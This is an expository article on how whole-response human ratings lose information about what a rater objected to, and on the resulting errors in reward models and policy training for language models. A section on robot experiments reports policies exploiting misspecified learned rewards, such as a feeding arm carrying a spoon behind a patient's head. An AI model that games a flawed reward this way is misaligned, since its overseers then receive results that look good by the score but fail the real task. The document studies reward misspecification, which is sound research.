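# Referent ambiguity in human feedback on long model outputs

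## How a judgement about one passage becomes a score for the whole response

Companies that build chatbots train them partly on human ratings of their answers. A rating usually applies to a whole answer, even when the rater was reacting to one sentence. The referent of a piece of feedback is the part or quality of the response that it is about, and referent ambiguity is uncertainty about what that referent is. A thousand-word answer leaves much more room for this ambiguity than a one-line answer does. Standard training does nothing to resolve it and treats the rating as a judgement of everything in the answer.

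Suppose a reader asks a chatbot for a history of the Suez Canal. Thirty-nine of the answer's forty sentences are accurate and clear, but one says the canal opened in 1896 instead of 1869. The reader knows the correct date, loses confidence in the answer and clicks thumbs-down. The company receives the question, the answer and the negative rating, but no record that the rating was about the date.

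A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Researchers call the model under training the policy, because it works as a rule for choosing the next token. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts that rule. People compare responses, and each comparison yields a preference pair, which consists of two responses to the same prompt and a label for the better one. Engineers use these pairs to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number. The policy then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI set the pattern with its InstructGPT models, which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes.

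The information that the thumbs-down was about the year 1896 can be lost at three points: the form on which the person records the judgement, the reward model, and the update to the policy.

### What the rating form records

For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. They also gave an overall quality score from 1 to 7 and made a series of yes-or-no judgements, including one on hallucination, meaning invented content. A "yes" shows that the response contains invented content somewhere, but not which sentence it is in. But the reward model learned from the rankings. A ranking of nine responses produces 36 pairs, none of which records which passage led to the preference or why.

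The contractors agreed with each other about which response was better 72.6% of the time. Two people who choose the same response count as agreeing even if one rejected the alternative because it had a wrong date and the other rejected it because it rambled.

A whole-response label is a rating or preference that covers an entire response and comes with no location or reason. In *Bridging the Gap*, a 2023 survey of feedback formats, Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues give an example of what such a label leaves out. A Portuguese sentence meaning that the best food in the world is Portuguese is machine-translated as "The worst food in the world are Portuguese." One form of feedback is the score 0.7. Another is a list of error spans, which are continuous stretches of text within a response. The list marks "worst" as a major accuracy error and "are" as a minor fluency error. Someone who gives the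 0.7 may have noticed the same two words, but the score doesn't identify them. Fernandes and colleagues judge that neither scores nor rankings can capture detailed information about what is wrong with an output. They also count single scores among the simplest formats to collect and use, which largely explains why such scores are still used.

In a preference pair, the referent may be a fault in the losing response or a merit in the winning one, so finding it means searching two texts instead of one.

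### What the reward model learns from one label

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains it, each item has a hidden strength, and people's choices are a noisy reflection of those strengths. If r_A and r_B are the scores of responses A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

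The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. If the person chose A, training adjusts the reward model to reduce the loss −log σ(r_A − r_B), which widens A's lead.

To see what this does to the parts of a response, suppose that the score of a response is the sum of scores for its segments, say its sentences. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made the same assumption about video. Their raters compared clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and the model's score for a clip was the sum of its scores for the moments in it. For text, write

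r_A = a₁ + a₂ + … + a_n and r_B = b₁ + b₂ + … + b_m.

Differentiate the loss with respect to any one of A's segments, and the downhill direction comes out the same for all of them:

push on each a_i = 1 − σ(r_A − r_B), and push on each b_j = −(1 − σ(r_A − r_B)).

The right-hand side does not depend on i, so the change is the same size for every sentence. Suppose B is the Suez history with the wrong year, A is a history without that error, and the reward model initially scores them equally. Then the score of every sentence in A rises by 0.5 times the learning rate, and the score of every sentence in B falls by the same amount. The sentence about 1896 is lowered as much as the sentence about Ferdinand de Lesseps. If the reward model already scored A three points higher, each change would be about 0.05 times the learning rate.

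A reward model can still learn that wrong dates are bad, but only from many pairs. Training lowers the score for the kinds of sentences that appear mainly in losing responses, while its effects on those that appear equally often in winning and losing responses cancel out. The model therefore has to infer the referent from the statistics of the whole dataset, which works only if the thing people object to varies separately from other things and the model can detect it.

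The sum is exact in one common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method, which trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. A response's implicit score is, up to a constant factor, the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under a reference model. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so this logarithm is a sum over tokens. In the policy update, each pair has one weight, proportional to the 1 − σ above, which applies to every token of the winner and, with the sign reversed, to every token of the loser.

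A separate reward model usually computes one number from the network's internal state at the end of the response, rather than adding up scores for each part. Training on the label moves that number up or down, and the adjustment spreads back through the network according to how sensitive the number already was to each part of the text. Some parts therefore affect the update more than others, regardless of which part the person had in mind.

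*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) reports that people's choices between two segments of behaviour varied with the value of the situations in which the segments began and ended, even when the difference in summed reward was the same. Length also affects how many things a judgement could refer to. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds, and a contractor took three to five seconds to answer. A label on a clip that short has few possible referents, while a label on a forty-sentence history has at least forty.

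### One advantage for every token

The third break comes when the score is used to train the policy. Training changes the probability of individual tokens, but it has only one score for the whole response. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this a granularity mismatch in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*.

REINFORCE is the oldest and simplest of the algorithms in use. In the version for language models that the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, the update for a response of T tokens is

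(R − b) × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T).

Here R is the response's score and b is a baseline, such as the typical score for that prompt. Each g_t is the change to the policy that would make token t more likely, given the text before it. The factor R − b serves as the advantage, which sets how strongly training makes a token more or less likely. It is outside the bracket, so it is the same for all T tokens.

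Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, keeps this feature. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the method for training a mathematics model. The policy writes a group of responses to one question, the reward model scores them, and each score becomes an advantage by subtraction of the group's mean and division by its standard deviation. If three Suez histories score 1 and the one with the wrong year scores 0, the mean is 0.75 and the advantage of the faulty history is about −1.7. Every token in it gets −1.7: the four digits of the year, the commas, the accurate account of the 1956 crisis. (Equal advantage does not mean equal change. A token that the policy was almost certain to write barely moves whatever its advantage is. But that difference comes from the policy's confidence and has no connection with the reader's complaint.)

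Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, can localise credit to some extent because it trains a value model alongside the policy. The value model takes in a partial response and predicts the finished response's score. Suppose it predicts 0.8 for the Suez history until the wrong year for the opening appears, then 0.2 through to the end, where the actual score is also 0.2. The simplest estimate of a token's advantage is the change in prediction it causes. This is −0.6 at the wrong year and zero everywhere else, so the penalty falls only on the error.

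That estimate is only as accurate as the predictions. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) gives a general formula with a parameter, λ, that runs from 0 to 1. At λ = 0 the advantage is the change in prediction. At λ = 1 it is the final score minus the prediction just before the token, so in the example everything up to and including the wrong year gets −0.6 and everything after it gets zero. Estimates at λ = 1 are right on average even when the value model is poor, but they are much noisier than estimates at λ = 0, which carry over every error in the value model.

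Those mistakes can be large. *DeepSeekMath* points out that the reward model usually scores only the last token, which makes it hard to train a value model that is accurate at every token before it. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) stopped a 7-billion-parameter model at intermediate steps in competition mathematics problems and let it finish 256 times from each step to estimate the true chance of success. They then checked whether the value model gave its highest prediction to the best of five possible next steps. For most of training it did little better than chance (one in five), even though it looked well trained by the usual summary statistic.

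When Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced the value model's predictions with averages over nine fresh completions, the policy reached PPO's best accuracy with 2.8 times fewer updates and in about two-thirds of the time. So better localisation helps, at least in mathematics with an automatic check on the final answer. They did not test human ratings of prose. They also acknowledge that methods that give every token the same weight, such as GRPO and DPO, still often perform well.

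### Noise, and why it differs from error

One reason those methods can work is that a shared advantage is unbiased for whatever reward it receives. Suppose that 20% of the policy's Suez histories contain the wrong year, that the reward is 0 for those and 1 for the rest, and that the baseline is the average, 0.8. The wrong year gets −0.8 every time it appears. A harmless opening sentence that is equally common in good and bad histories gets −0.8 a fifth of the time and +0.2 the rest of the time. These average to zero, so over enough samples the opening sentence is neither encouraged nor discouraged.

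On any single sample, the update makes the opening sentence more or less likely when it deserved neither, and these errors cancel only over many samples. Schulman and colleagues observe that the variance of the update gets worse with length, because the effect of each action is mixed up with the effects of all the actions before and after it. *AlphaGo Podcast Errata* (Jang, 2026) splits this variance into one term for each token and one for each pair of tokens. A response of T tokens has T(T − 1)/2 pairs, which is 499,500 pairs for 1,000 tokens. If the terms for pairs are mostly positive, the variance grows with the square of the length, which Jang presents as the worst case. A reward for each token would reduce the noise, since the update for a token could then ignore rewards that came before it, but Jang thinks nobody has a good way to score single tokens.

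Responses have grown longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, gives a length of around 500 tokens for a response in the early years of RLHF. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, averaged about 23,000 tokens on problems from a high-school mathematics competition, and AI agents using software tools over many steps routinely exceed 100,000.

More data reduces noise but does not correct errors in the reward. Schulman and colleagues make this distinction for value models, where high variance calls for more samples but bias can lead training to a poor result even with unlimited samples. The same reasoning applies one stage earlier, to the reward model. If it has learned to penalise the wrong thing, an unbiased algorithm with unlimited samples will converge precisely on a policy that avoids that thing.

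### Credit assignment and referent ambiguity

Referent ambiguity is uncertainty about what a person was judging when they clicked. It is easily confused with credit assignment, the task of taking the reward as given and working out which parts of the response earned it.

Solving either referent ambiguity or credit assignment can leave the other unsolved. Suppose a reader objects to the year "1896" in the Suez history, but the reward model penalises the response for its length. Perfect credit assignment would correctly trace the low score to the surplus paragraphs, but the score still wouldn't reflect the reader's complaint. If the reader instead circles "1896", the referent is clear, but the policy may have written that year because an earlier sentence put the start of digging in 1886. Training would still have to trace the error to that sentence.

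The two questions also call for different evidence. Researchers can test credit for a given reward by rewinding the response to just before a sentence, letting the policy continue in other ways, and comparing the scores. Zhang defines credit in roughly these terms, as the expected difference in reward between what the model wrote and a stated alternative, starting from the same point. A reader's reaction can't be rerun this way. A company could show that person a copy with the year corrected, or ask them, but it can't do either with only a log of old thumbs-downs.

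Zhang also proves that a log can be useless even for telling whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose a hidden condition holds half the time. The system takes action 1 when the condition holds and action 0 when it doesn't, and the reward is always 1. The log therefore doesn't record what action 0 would have earned when the condition held, or action 1 when it didn't. Depending on those missing outcomes, action 1 could be half a point better or half a point worse than action 0 on average, and the log would be identical. Zhang is writing about agents whose surroundings are partly hidden, but a rating log similarly omits what a reader paid attention to.

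Most research uses the terms "credit assignment" or "granularity" without separating the two questions, so it helps to know which one each remedy addresses. Reward redistribution is a method of credit assignment that uses the whole-response score as given and divides it among the response's tokens or segments. Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result, so the referent remains as wide as the response. Process supervision gives feedback on each intermediate step, which narrows the referent to a step before training begins. Self-distillation trains a model to match the predictions it makes when given extra information, such as a written complaint, and can carry the referent into training if the complaint specifies it.

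### A harmless caveat takes the blame

A small calculation brings out what happens when the reward model cannot detect the referent. Suppose that 20% of a chatbot's answers contain a false claim. Some answers also carry a harmless caveat, such as "sources differ on some of these dates". The caveat appears in 80% of the answers with a false claim and in 30% of the others, perhaps because the chatbot tends to hedge where its knowledge is thin. Readers do not mind the caveat at all. They give a thumbs-down to 70% of answers with a false claim and to 10% of answers without one. For 1,000 answers, the counts are these:

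| Kind of answer | Answers | Thumbs-down | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim, caveat | 160 | 112 | 70% |
| False claim, no caveat | 40 | 28 | 70% |
| No false claim, caveat | 240 | 24 | 10% |
| No false claim, no caveat | 560 | 56 | 10% |

Among answers that all contain the false claim, or all lack it, the caveat makes no difference to the ratings. But the reward model has no record of when the Suez Canal opened, so it can detect the caveat and not the false claim. Of the 400 answers with the caveat, 136 (34%) got a thumbs-down, compared with 84 (14%) of the 600 without it. The model will therefore predict the ratings best by penalising the caveat.

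The caveat is a spurious feature, meaning that it goes with bad ratings in the data without causing them. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) draws the same distinction between causal attributes of an answer, such as factuality, and spurious ones, such as length and formatting. Statisticians call the resulting mistake omitted-variable bias, which Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat as unavoidable whenever a reward model leaves out something that drives people's ratings. Collecting a hundred times as many answers would make the estimates of 34% and 14% more precise, but it would not narrow the gap between them. Preference pairs have the same problem, since answers with the caveat would lose more of their comparisons.

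The gap would shrink from 20 points to 13 if the reward model could recognise half of the false claims, whether or not they came with a caveat. Among the answers it had not flagged, the rates would then be 25% with the caveat and 12% without.

More data does help, though slowly, when the reward model can detect the true cause but the data seldom separate it from something else. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated preferences that depended on two qualities of real answers, truthfulness and instruction-following. When the two had a correlation of 0.6 in training, the reward model correctly predicted 67.8% of new choices if the correlation held and 59.7% if it was reversed. The natural correlation in their source dataset is 0.63. They recommend deliberately varying such features when collecting data, and asking people for the reasons behind their preferences. Later experiments found that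 real reward models had learned preferences for several spurious features of this kind.

In the caveat example, a reason as short as "wrong year" would have shown that the reader was not objecting to the caveat. Without a reason, the policy is trained on a reward that penalises hedging, and it learns to leave the caveat out. If nothing else about the answers changes, the thumbs-down rate predicted by the reward model falls from 22% to 14%, but the actual rate stays at 22% because the answers still contain the same false claims that readers object to.

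## What annotators read before they choose between two responses

A whole-response label covers every sentence of a response, including any the annotator skipped. To find out what people skip, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (*Tracing How Annotators Think*, 2025) recorded how annotators read while choosing between two chatbot responses. Their dataset, PreferRead, holds 1,000 preference pairs from the "helpful" part of a public Anthropic dataset, each judged by three people. The 300 participants came from the crowdsourcing site Prolific, and each judged ten pairs for a flat $3.

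### Reading through a blur

All the text stayed blurred except for a small window around the mouse pointer, so participants had to move the pointer along the lines to read. The software logged when the pointer entered and left each character, and the researchers added up the times for a word's characters to get the length of each visit to that word. They threw out visits shorter than 160 milliseconds, when the pointer was probably just passing over, and visits longer than four seconds, when the person had probably stopped reading. They added up the remaining visits to get a reading time for each word, converted these times to z-scores (the number of standard deviations above or below the average), and sorted them into five bins from "very short" to "very long", with a sixth for words that had no recorded time.

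A record of an annotator's attention shows which parts of a response they focused on, but not what they thought of them. In one item, the user wanted interesting flavourings for beef patties, and one response included an off-topic remark about mayonnaise as a weapon. The annotator lingered on that remark, then chose the response that contained it.

### Where the reading stopped

Participants rarely skipped words at the start of a response but skipped more as it went on. On average, they skipped 21.71 words in the response they rejected and 15.63 in the one they chose, although rejected responses were slightly shorter (130 words on average, against 142). De Langis and colleagues suggest that annotators often recognise the weaker response early and stop reading it. The figures would also fit the reverse explanation, that people tend to choose whichever response they happened to read more of.

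On average, only 55% of the words in a response got at least 160 milliseconds. That sounds worse than it is. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, used an eye tracker on 24 people who read ordinary, unblurred responses averaging 58 words, and their eyes never settled on about half of the words. Readers take in many short or predictable words without looking straight at them. The evidence for partial reading is therefore the position of the skipped words, not their total number. (The skip counts must also use a stricter definition than the coverage figure, because 45% of a typical response would be about 60 words. The paper doesn't give that definition.)

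*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) reports that people also gave more attention to the early part of a response than to the rest when the text was in plain view. When two responses were side by side, they focused on the opening words of the right-hand one and the top middle of the left-hand one, so the screen layout partly determined which words they noticed.

The eye-tracking results complicate the idea that annotators give up on bad responses. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues found that people spent slightly more time per word reading rejected responses than preferred ones, though the "rejected" labels came from the original dataset rather than from these readers. Annotators may still give up on bad responses, since a reader could puzzle over a faulty opening and then abandon the rest.

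### What a label does to unread words

If an annotator stops after sentence 25 of the forty-sentence Suez history and then prefers it, the simple sum model from the previous section raises the scores of sentences 26 to 40 as much as those of the first 25. As long as the unread sentences are unrelated to the ones the annotator read, their score changes are noise that averages out over many pairs.

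Any drop in reading towards the end of a response, however, reduces the penalty for errors there. The percentages in this example are invented, since PreferRead doesn't measure how often annotators miss errors. Suppose 90% of annotators read the opening and 50% read the ending, and a response with a false date loses 80% of its comparisons when the annotator reads the date and 50% when the annotator doesn't. The response then loses 77% of comparisons if the date is in the opening and 65% if it is at the end. In the Bradley–Terry model, those rates correspond to score gaps of about 1.2 and 0.6 points. A reward model that fits the labels perfectly would therefore give the late error about half the penalty, and more labels from similar readers wouldn't correct this.

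### Do annotators look at the same words?

The three annotators who compared each pair of responses often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.25. With two equally popular options, this means that two annotators pick the same response a little over 62% of the time.

De Langis and colleagues also compared the words that pairs of annotators focused on, using the Jaccard index, which is the number of words both focused on divided by the number at least one focused on. It averaged 0.16 for annotators who agreed on the better response and 0.13 for those who disagreed, a difference that was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Even annotators who agreed had apparently focused on largely different words, so their shared label is weak evidence of a shared referent.

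The low overlap is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report how much overlap to expect by chance. Its definition of a "focused" word is also loose, since it includes any word whose reading time was not in the "very short" bin. Two people who each picked 28% of the words at random would score 0.16, and two who each picked 55%, the average coverage, would score 0.38. The focused words must therefore be a much smaller set than the covered ones, yet under the published definition most covered words should qualify. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the index is weak evidence about how far annotators' attention diverges. Later experiments test this more directly by asking annotators to mark the passages they object to.

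There is also evidence that skipping does little harm to agreement between annotators. Those who agreed had covered 58% of the words, and those who disagreed had covered 57%. Annotators who disagreed read more slowly and went back and forth more between the two responses, as one would expect if those pairs were harder to decide. Agreement doesn't show that a judgment is accurate, though, because two people who both stop halfway can agree and miss the same error in the last paragraph.

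The interface may also have exaggerated the skipping. Psychologists had previously used this kind of mouse tracking on texts of one or two sentences, and the main complaint in a pilot study was that it slowed people down. The slower reading and the flat fee both gave annotators good reason to stop early.

The results also can't be applied directly to long outputs. De Langis and colleagues left out the longest 10% of items, and no response in the final set exceeded 338 words. Their data support a decline in attention within a few hundred words, but don't show whether it continues at the same rate or how much of a 3,000-word report an annotator reads. Readers of a long report might jump between headings or go straight to the conclusion, in which case they would neglect the middle.

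### How one quality colours the judgement of another

People who read a passage do not necessarily judge it on its own merits. In an experiment on chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine, *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) found that people rated correct answers only slightly more accurate than incorrect ones, with averages of 3.776 and 3.628.

 That leaves plenty of room for other qualities of an answer to shape the verdict on its accuracy.

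In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers check responses for ten kinds of error and another group give overall scores from 1 to 5. Some of the responses were planted ones that the same model had written for a different prompt. These were irrelevant, but their facts were no more likely to be wrong, and the instructions told the workers to judge facts regardless of the request. The workers still marked them as containing more factual errors and more self-contradictions. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an overall impression first and then find faults to match it, which psychologists call a halo effect. Even when annotators are asked specifically about factual errors, they may therefore be judging relevance.

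Their second experiment varied tone. Hidden instructions told the models to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or with authority. Crowdworkers looked for factual errors, and the researchers checked a subset themselves. Leaving out refusals, the shares of responses with a factual error were:

| Style of response | Found by crowdworkers | Found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
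| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers got the order of accuracy backwards. They thought the cautious responses were the least accurate, although the researchers counted half as many errors in them as in the assertive ones, partly because the cautious responses were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers' figures come from only about 60 responses per style, so the gap between 20.3% and 24.6% amounts to two or three responses. The crowdworkers' tendency to miss errors is much clearer. In the earlier Suez example, the reward model treated a harmless caveat as the fault although readers didn't mind it, whereas here the annotators themselves penalize caution and record it as a factual error.

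Factual errors also had little weight in the overall scores, far less than refusals to answer. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality at 0.68, although the correlation alone doesn't show which influenced the other.

People sometimes react to how an answer is displayed rather than to its text. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) compared chatbot answers that appeared all at once with answers that appeared gradually. Instant answers did worse in users' votes, by 19 percentage points when answers averaged under 300 characters and by 48 points when they averaged over 1,500.

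### Pairwise choices against rubrics

An obvious remedy for overall judgements that mix so many things together is to ask about each quality separately. The form of the question also affects the answer. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected both 1-to-7 ratings and pairwise choices for the same responses, and the two disagreed in 59% of 500 human comparisons. In most of these, only one method produced a tie, but in 14% of comparisons the preference flipped. In one example, people comparing two responses liked one of them for its density, while people rating it alone marked it down for being dense.

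Scoring outputs against separate criteria did not do better than picking the better of two outputs in a test with lawyers. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers assessed AI-written work on 30 legal tasks. The researchers had instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write at three levels of quality, so they knew the intended ranking of the outputs. On some tasks, the lawyers scored each output against a rubric, a list of criteria that legal experts had written for that task. On others, they picked the better of two outputs.

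Pairwise choices matched the intended order 66.9% of the time, against 54.2% for rubric scores, where chance is 50%. They also took a median of 1.9 minutes each, compared with 4.7 for a rubric. When the researchers pooled the judgements on each task, the average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for pairwise choices and 0.150 for rubrics. Pooling many modestly accurate choices cancels much of their noise, so the 0.908 reflects the group's reliability more than any one lawyer's. Pairwise choices kept their advantage in both litigation and transactional work and at every level of experience, though it shrank to five points among lawyers with 20 or more years in practice.

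Part of the problem was that the better and worse outputs got the same number of points in about three-quarters of the comparisons on single criteria. Other rubrics might distinguish outputs better, but a rubric narrows the referent only to qualities that its writers thought to list. A pairwise choice can reflect qualities they left out, but it doesn't record which ones.

One of those qualities was probably length. In 99.3% of the original comparisons, the output meant to be better was also longer. Yang and colleagues therefore kept the "excellent" outputs and had the model rewrite the weaker ones to be longer. In 300 comparisons by lawyers who had judged the original pairs, preference for the excellent output fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

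To estimate the part played by length, they assumed that being longer had helped the excellent output exactly as much as being shorter now hurt it. With Q for everything else about the outputs and L for length,

0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L and 0.437 = 0.5 + Q − L.

This gives L = 0.133 and Q = 0.070, so length accounts for about 66% of the original 20-point advantage. The 95% interval is wide, from roughly 44% to 94%. A longer memo may contain more useful analysis, and rewriting a memo to a target length may change its quality in other ways, so the figure doesn't prove that the lawyers were biased.

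The timings suggest that the lawyers did not read everything. In half of the original pairs, one output was at least 595 words longer than the other. Reading 595 words at 250 words a minute takes 2.4 minutes, longer than the median time for a whole comparison. Some of the text was already familiar because each output appeared in two comparisons, but skimming still seems likely. The size of the gap made no clear difference, as if the lawyers noticed which output was longer but gave little weight to how much longer it was.

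Bansal and colleagues found no sign that annotators preferred longer responses, but the responses in their study were at most 128 tokens long, short enough to read in full.

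## Reward models trained on preferences without reasons

Even when annotators read every word and judge it fairly, their preference labels don't identify what they judged, so the reward model has to infer it. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using labels free of human error. They decided every comparison with a formula, so they knew exactly what each preference was about, but the reward model received only the labels.

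### Three robots and a known reward

The experiments used simulated robots. One arm had to reach a target, another had to feed a patient with a spoon, and a third had to scratch an itch on a patient's arm. Each task had a formula for its true reward, which for the reaching arm depended only on the distance to the target and the effort of moving. Tien and colleagues trained an expert policy on the true reward, then replaced some of its actions with random ones. They varied the share of random actions to produce runs of varying quality, and in each pair of runs they labeled the one with the higher true reward as preferred.

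The largest training set had 52,326 pairs, one for every possible pairing of 324 runs. A small neural network learned a reward from these pairs using the Bradley–Terry formula, scoring each moment of a run and summing the scores. The researchers then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

| Task | Held-out pairs predicted correctly | Success rate, policy trained on learned reward | Success rate, policy trained on true reward | Learned reward of the two policies |
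|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | 45.0 and 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | 277.2 and 124.0 |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | 16.6 and 10.3 |

The last column shows that the learned reward scored these policies above the policies that could do the task, so poor training does not explain their failure. The reaching arm had learned to fold itself up and spin. The feeding robot carried the spoon towards the patient's mouth and then behind the head.

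### Why held-out accuracy misses the fault

The reward models passed a held-out test of 1,770 pairs from 60 separate runs, so they had not memorised their training pairs. The feeding task shows how a wrong reward can pass such a test.

Let d be the distance from the spoon to the mouth, positive in front of the face and negative behind it. The reward model should have learned to prefer a smaller |d|, but it learned, roughly, to prefer a lower d. In the training runs the spoon nearly always came from the front, where d and |d| are equal. A run that ends at 5 cm beats one that ends at 20 cm under either rule, so the labels fit both rules equally well. The held-out runs came from the same spoiled experts and also approached from the front, so both rules pass the test.

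Training the policy then changes what the reward model has to score, because it pushes the policy toward whatever behaviour scores highest, including behaviour that appears in none of the pairs. If the score is −d, a spoon at the mouth scores 0 and a spoon 15 cm behind the head scores +15. The true rule would give the second position −15, but hardly any pair in the training or test data has a spoon there.

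Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of a mistake, because it counts only which run scored higher. In the reaching data, faster joints were slightly correlated with higher reward, and the model learned a small positive weight for speed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this weight is 0.01 points per unit and that speeds in the data differ by at most 10 units. Speed then shifts a comparison by at most 0.1 points and rarely changes which run scores higher, but an arm that spins at 1,000 units would get 10 points for its speed.

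Higher accuracy did not guarantee a better policy. When Tien and colleagues added noise to the preferences, some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse policies than others that were trained on less data and scored 98.5%. The rewards learned from noisy preferences were closer to the true reward than those learned from clean preferences on the behaviour in the training data, but further from it on the behaviour of the resulting policies.

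New comparisons that include the policy's own behaviour could expose the reward model's fault, since anyone shown a spoon behind the patient's head would reject that behaviour. Tien and colleagues suggest collecting feedback in rounds for this reason, but explored the idea only briefly.

New comparisons help less when the reward model can't detect what the preference is about, as with the false claims behind the harmless caveat in the Suez example. In a separate experiment with a feeding robot, the researchers hid the food from the reward model. The robot's success rate fell from 97% to 4% because it brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so limits on what the robot could observe didn't cause the failures.

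### Length, lists and jargon in language models

A chatbot's answer has many features that correlate with its quality but aren't part of it. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text among the features that reward models can favour. On RewardBench 2, a standard test, *One Bias After Another* (2026) found a rank correlation between length and reward of 0.37 for one public reward model and 0.27 for another. *SteerRM* (2026) cites RM-Bench, where many reward models do little better than chance on hard comparisons that control for style. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) found that rewording responses without changing their meaning can even reverse a reward model's preference.

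Reward model benchmarks can contain the same surface cues that reward models use as shortcuts. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automatic search for surface features that predict the right answers in RewardBench 2. In one of the benchmark's six subsets, length and formatting distinguished the rejected responses, and nine of the ten strongest features did not depend on particular words. A reward model can therefore gain or lose points on that subset by reacting to formatting.

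None of this shows where the reward models' preferences came from. A correlation of 0.37 between length and reward might mean that annotators wanted thorough answers and the model learned to reward length instead. It might also mean that annotators like long answers, or that the longer answers in the test really were better. If annotators wanted thoroughness, the label no longer identifies what they were judging, and a reason could restore that information. If they like length for its own sake, the reward model has learned their preference correctly, and a reason would only confirm it.

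To separate these cases, a researcher has to change one feature of a response, keep the rest as fixed as possible, and have both people and the reward model judge the resulting pair. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote each response to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites, rather than one rewrite with the original, cancels out changes that any rewriting causes. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and four reward models scored the same pairs.

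Averaged over the features, the amount of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness, which is strong evidence of a preference that people don't share. However, the models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often.

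Reward models could learn a preference for jargon from their training data. When only one of two responses contained jargon, annotators chose the one with jargon 54.4% of the time, but people liked jargon less in the controlled pairs. One explanation is that jargon in ordinary answers accompanies something else people value, such as expertise. Another, suggested by Bharadwaj and colleagues, is that people notice a feature more when it is the only difference between two responses.

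Tien and colleagues could also separate the two sources of distortion, because their formula gave joint speed no value. Other designs can't separate them. In *JudgmentBench*, lawyers' comparisons of rewritten memos showed how length affected people, but no reward model judged the same memos. The correlations from RewardBench 2 describe reward models, but without human judgments of the same texts.

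The distinction matters when someone tries to correct a reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues exaggerated one feature in rejected responses and trained reward models to rank the altered versions below the chosen responses. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 points for jargon. For lists, it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% because the new data had taught the models to dislike lists, which people liked.

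Correcting one feature can also shift the problem to another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with GRPO and took points off the reward for every token. The answers became shorter, as intended. They also became more confident, and the model got fewer open factual questions right. Neither change appeared when training used no length penalty. (Some of the added confidence may be mechanical, because hedges take up words.)

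Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can show whether a correction has removed a bias or moved it elsewhere, even if the researcher knows the true reward of every response. They recommend training a policy on the corrected reward and then measuring several features of its responses. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough evidence of this kind.

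### Giving a reason with each preference

When a preference label doesn't specify what it is about, the obvious remedy is to record a reason with it. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, tested this on simulated robots with a method called ReCouPLe. In their main experiment, a robot chooses between two cubes and should handle the larger one. In training, the larger cube was always red when the task was to pick up a cube and always blue when the task was to place one in a bin. Each preference came with the reason "the cube is larger". For the test, they swapped the colours.

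The method turns everything into vectors. A trainable encoder converts a run of the robot into a vector φ, and a fixed language model converts the task description into θ and the reason into ψ. The reward is the inner product φ · θ. ReCouPLe then splits φ into a part that points along the reason and a remainder at right angles to it:

φ∥ = (φ · ψ / |ψ|²) ψ and φ⊥ = φ − φ∥.

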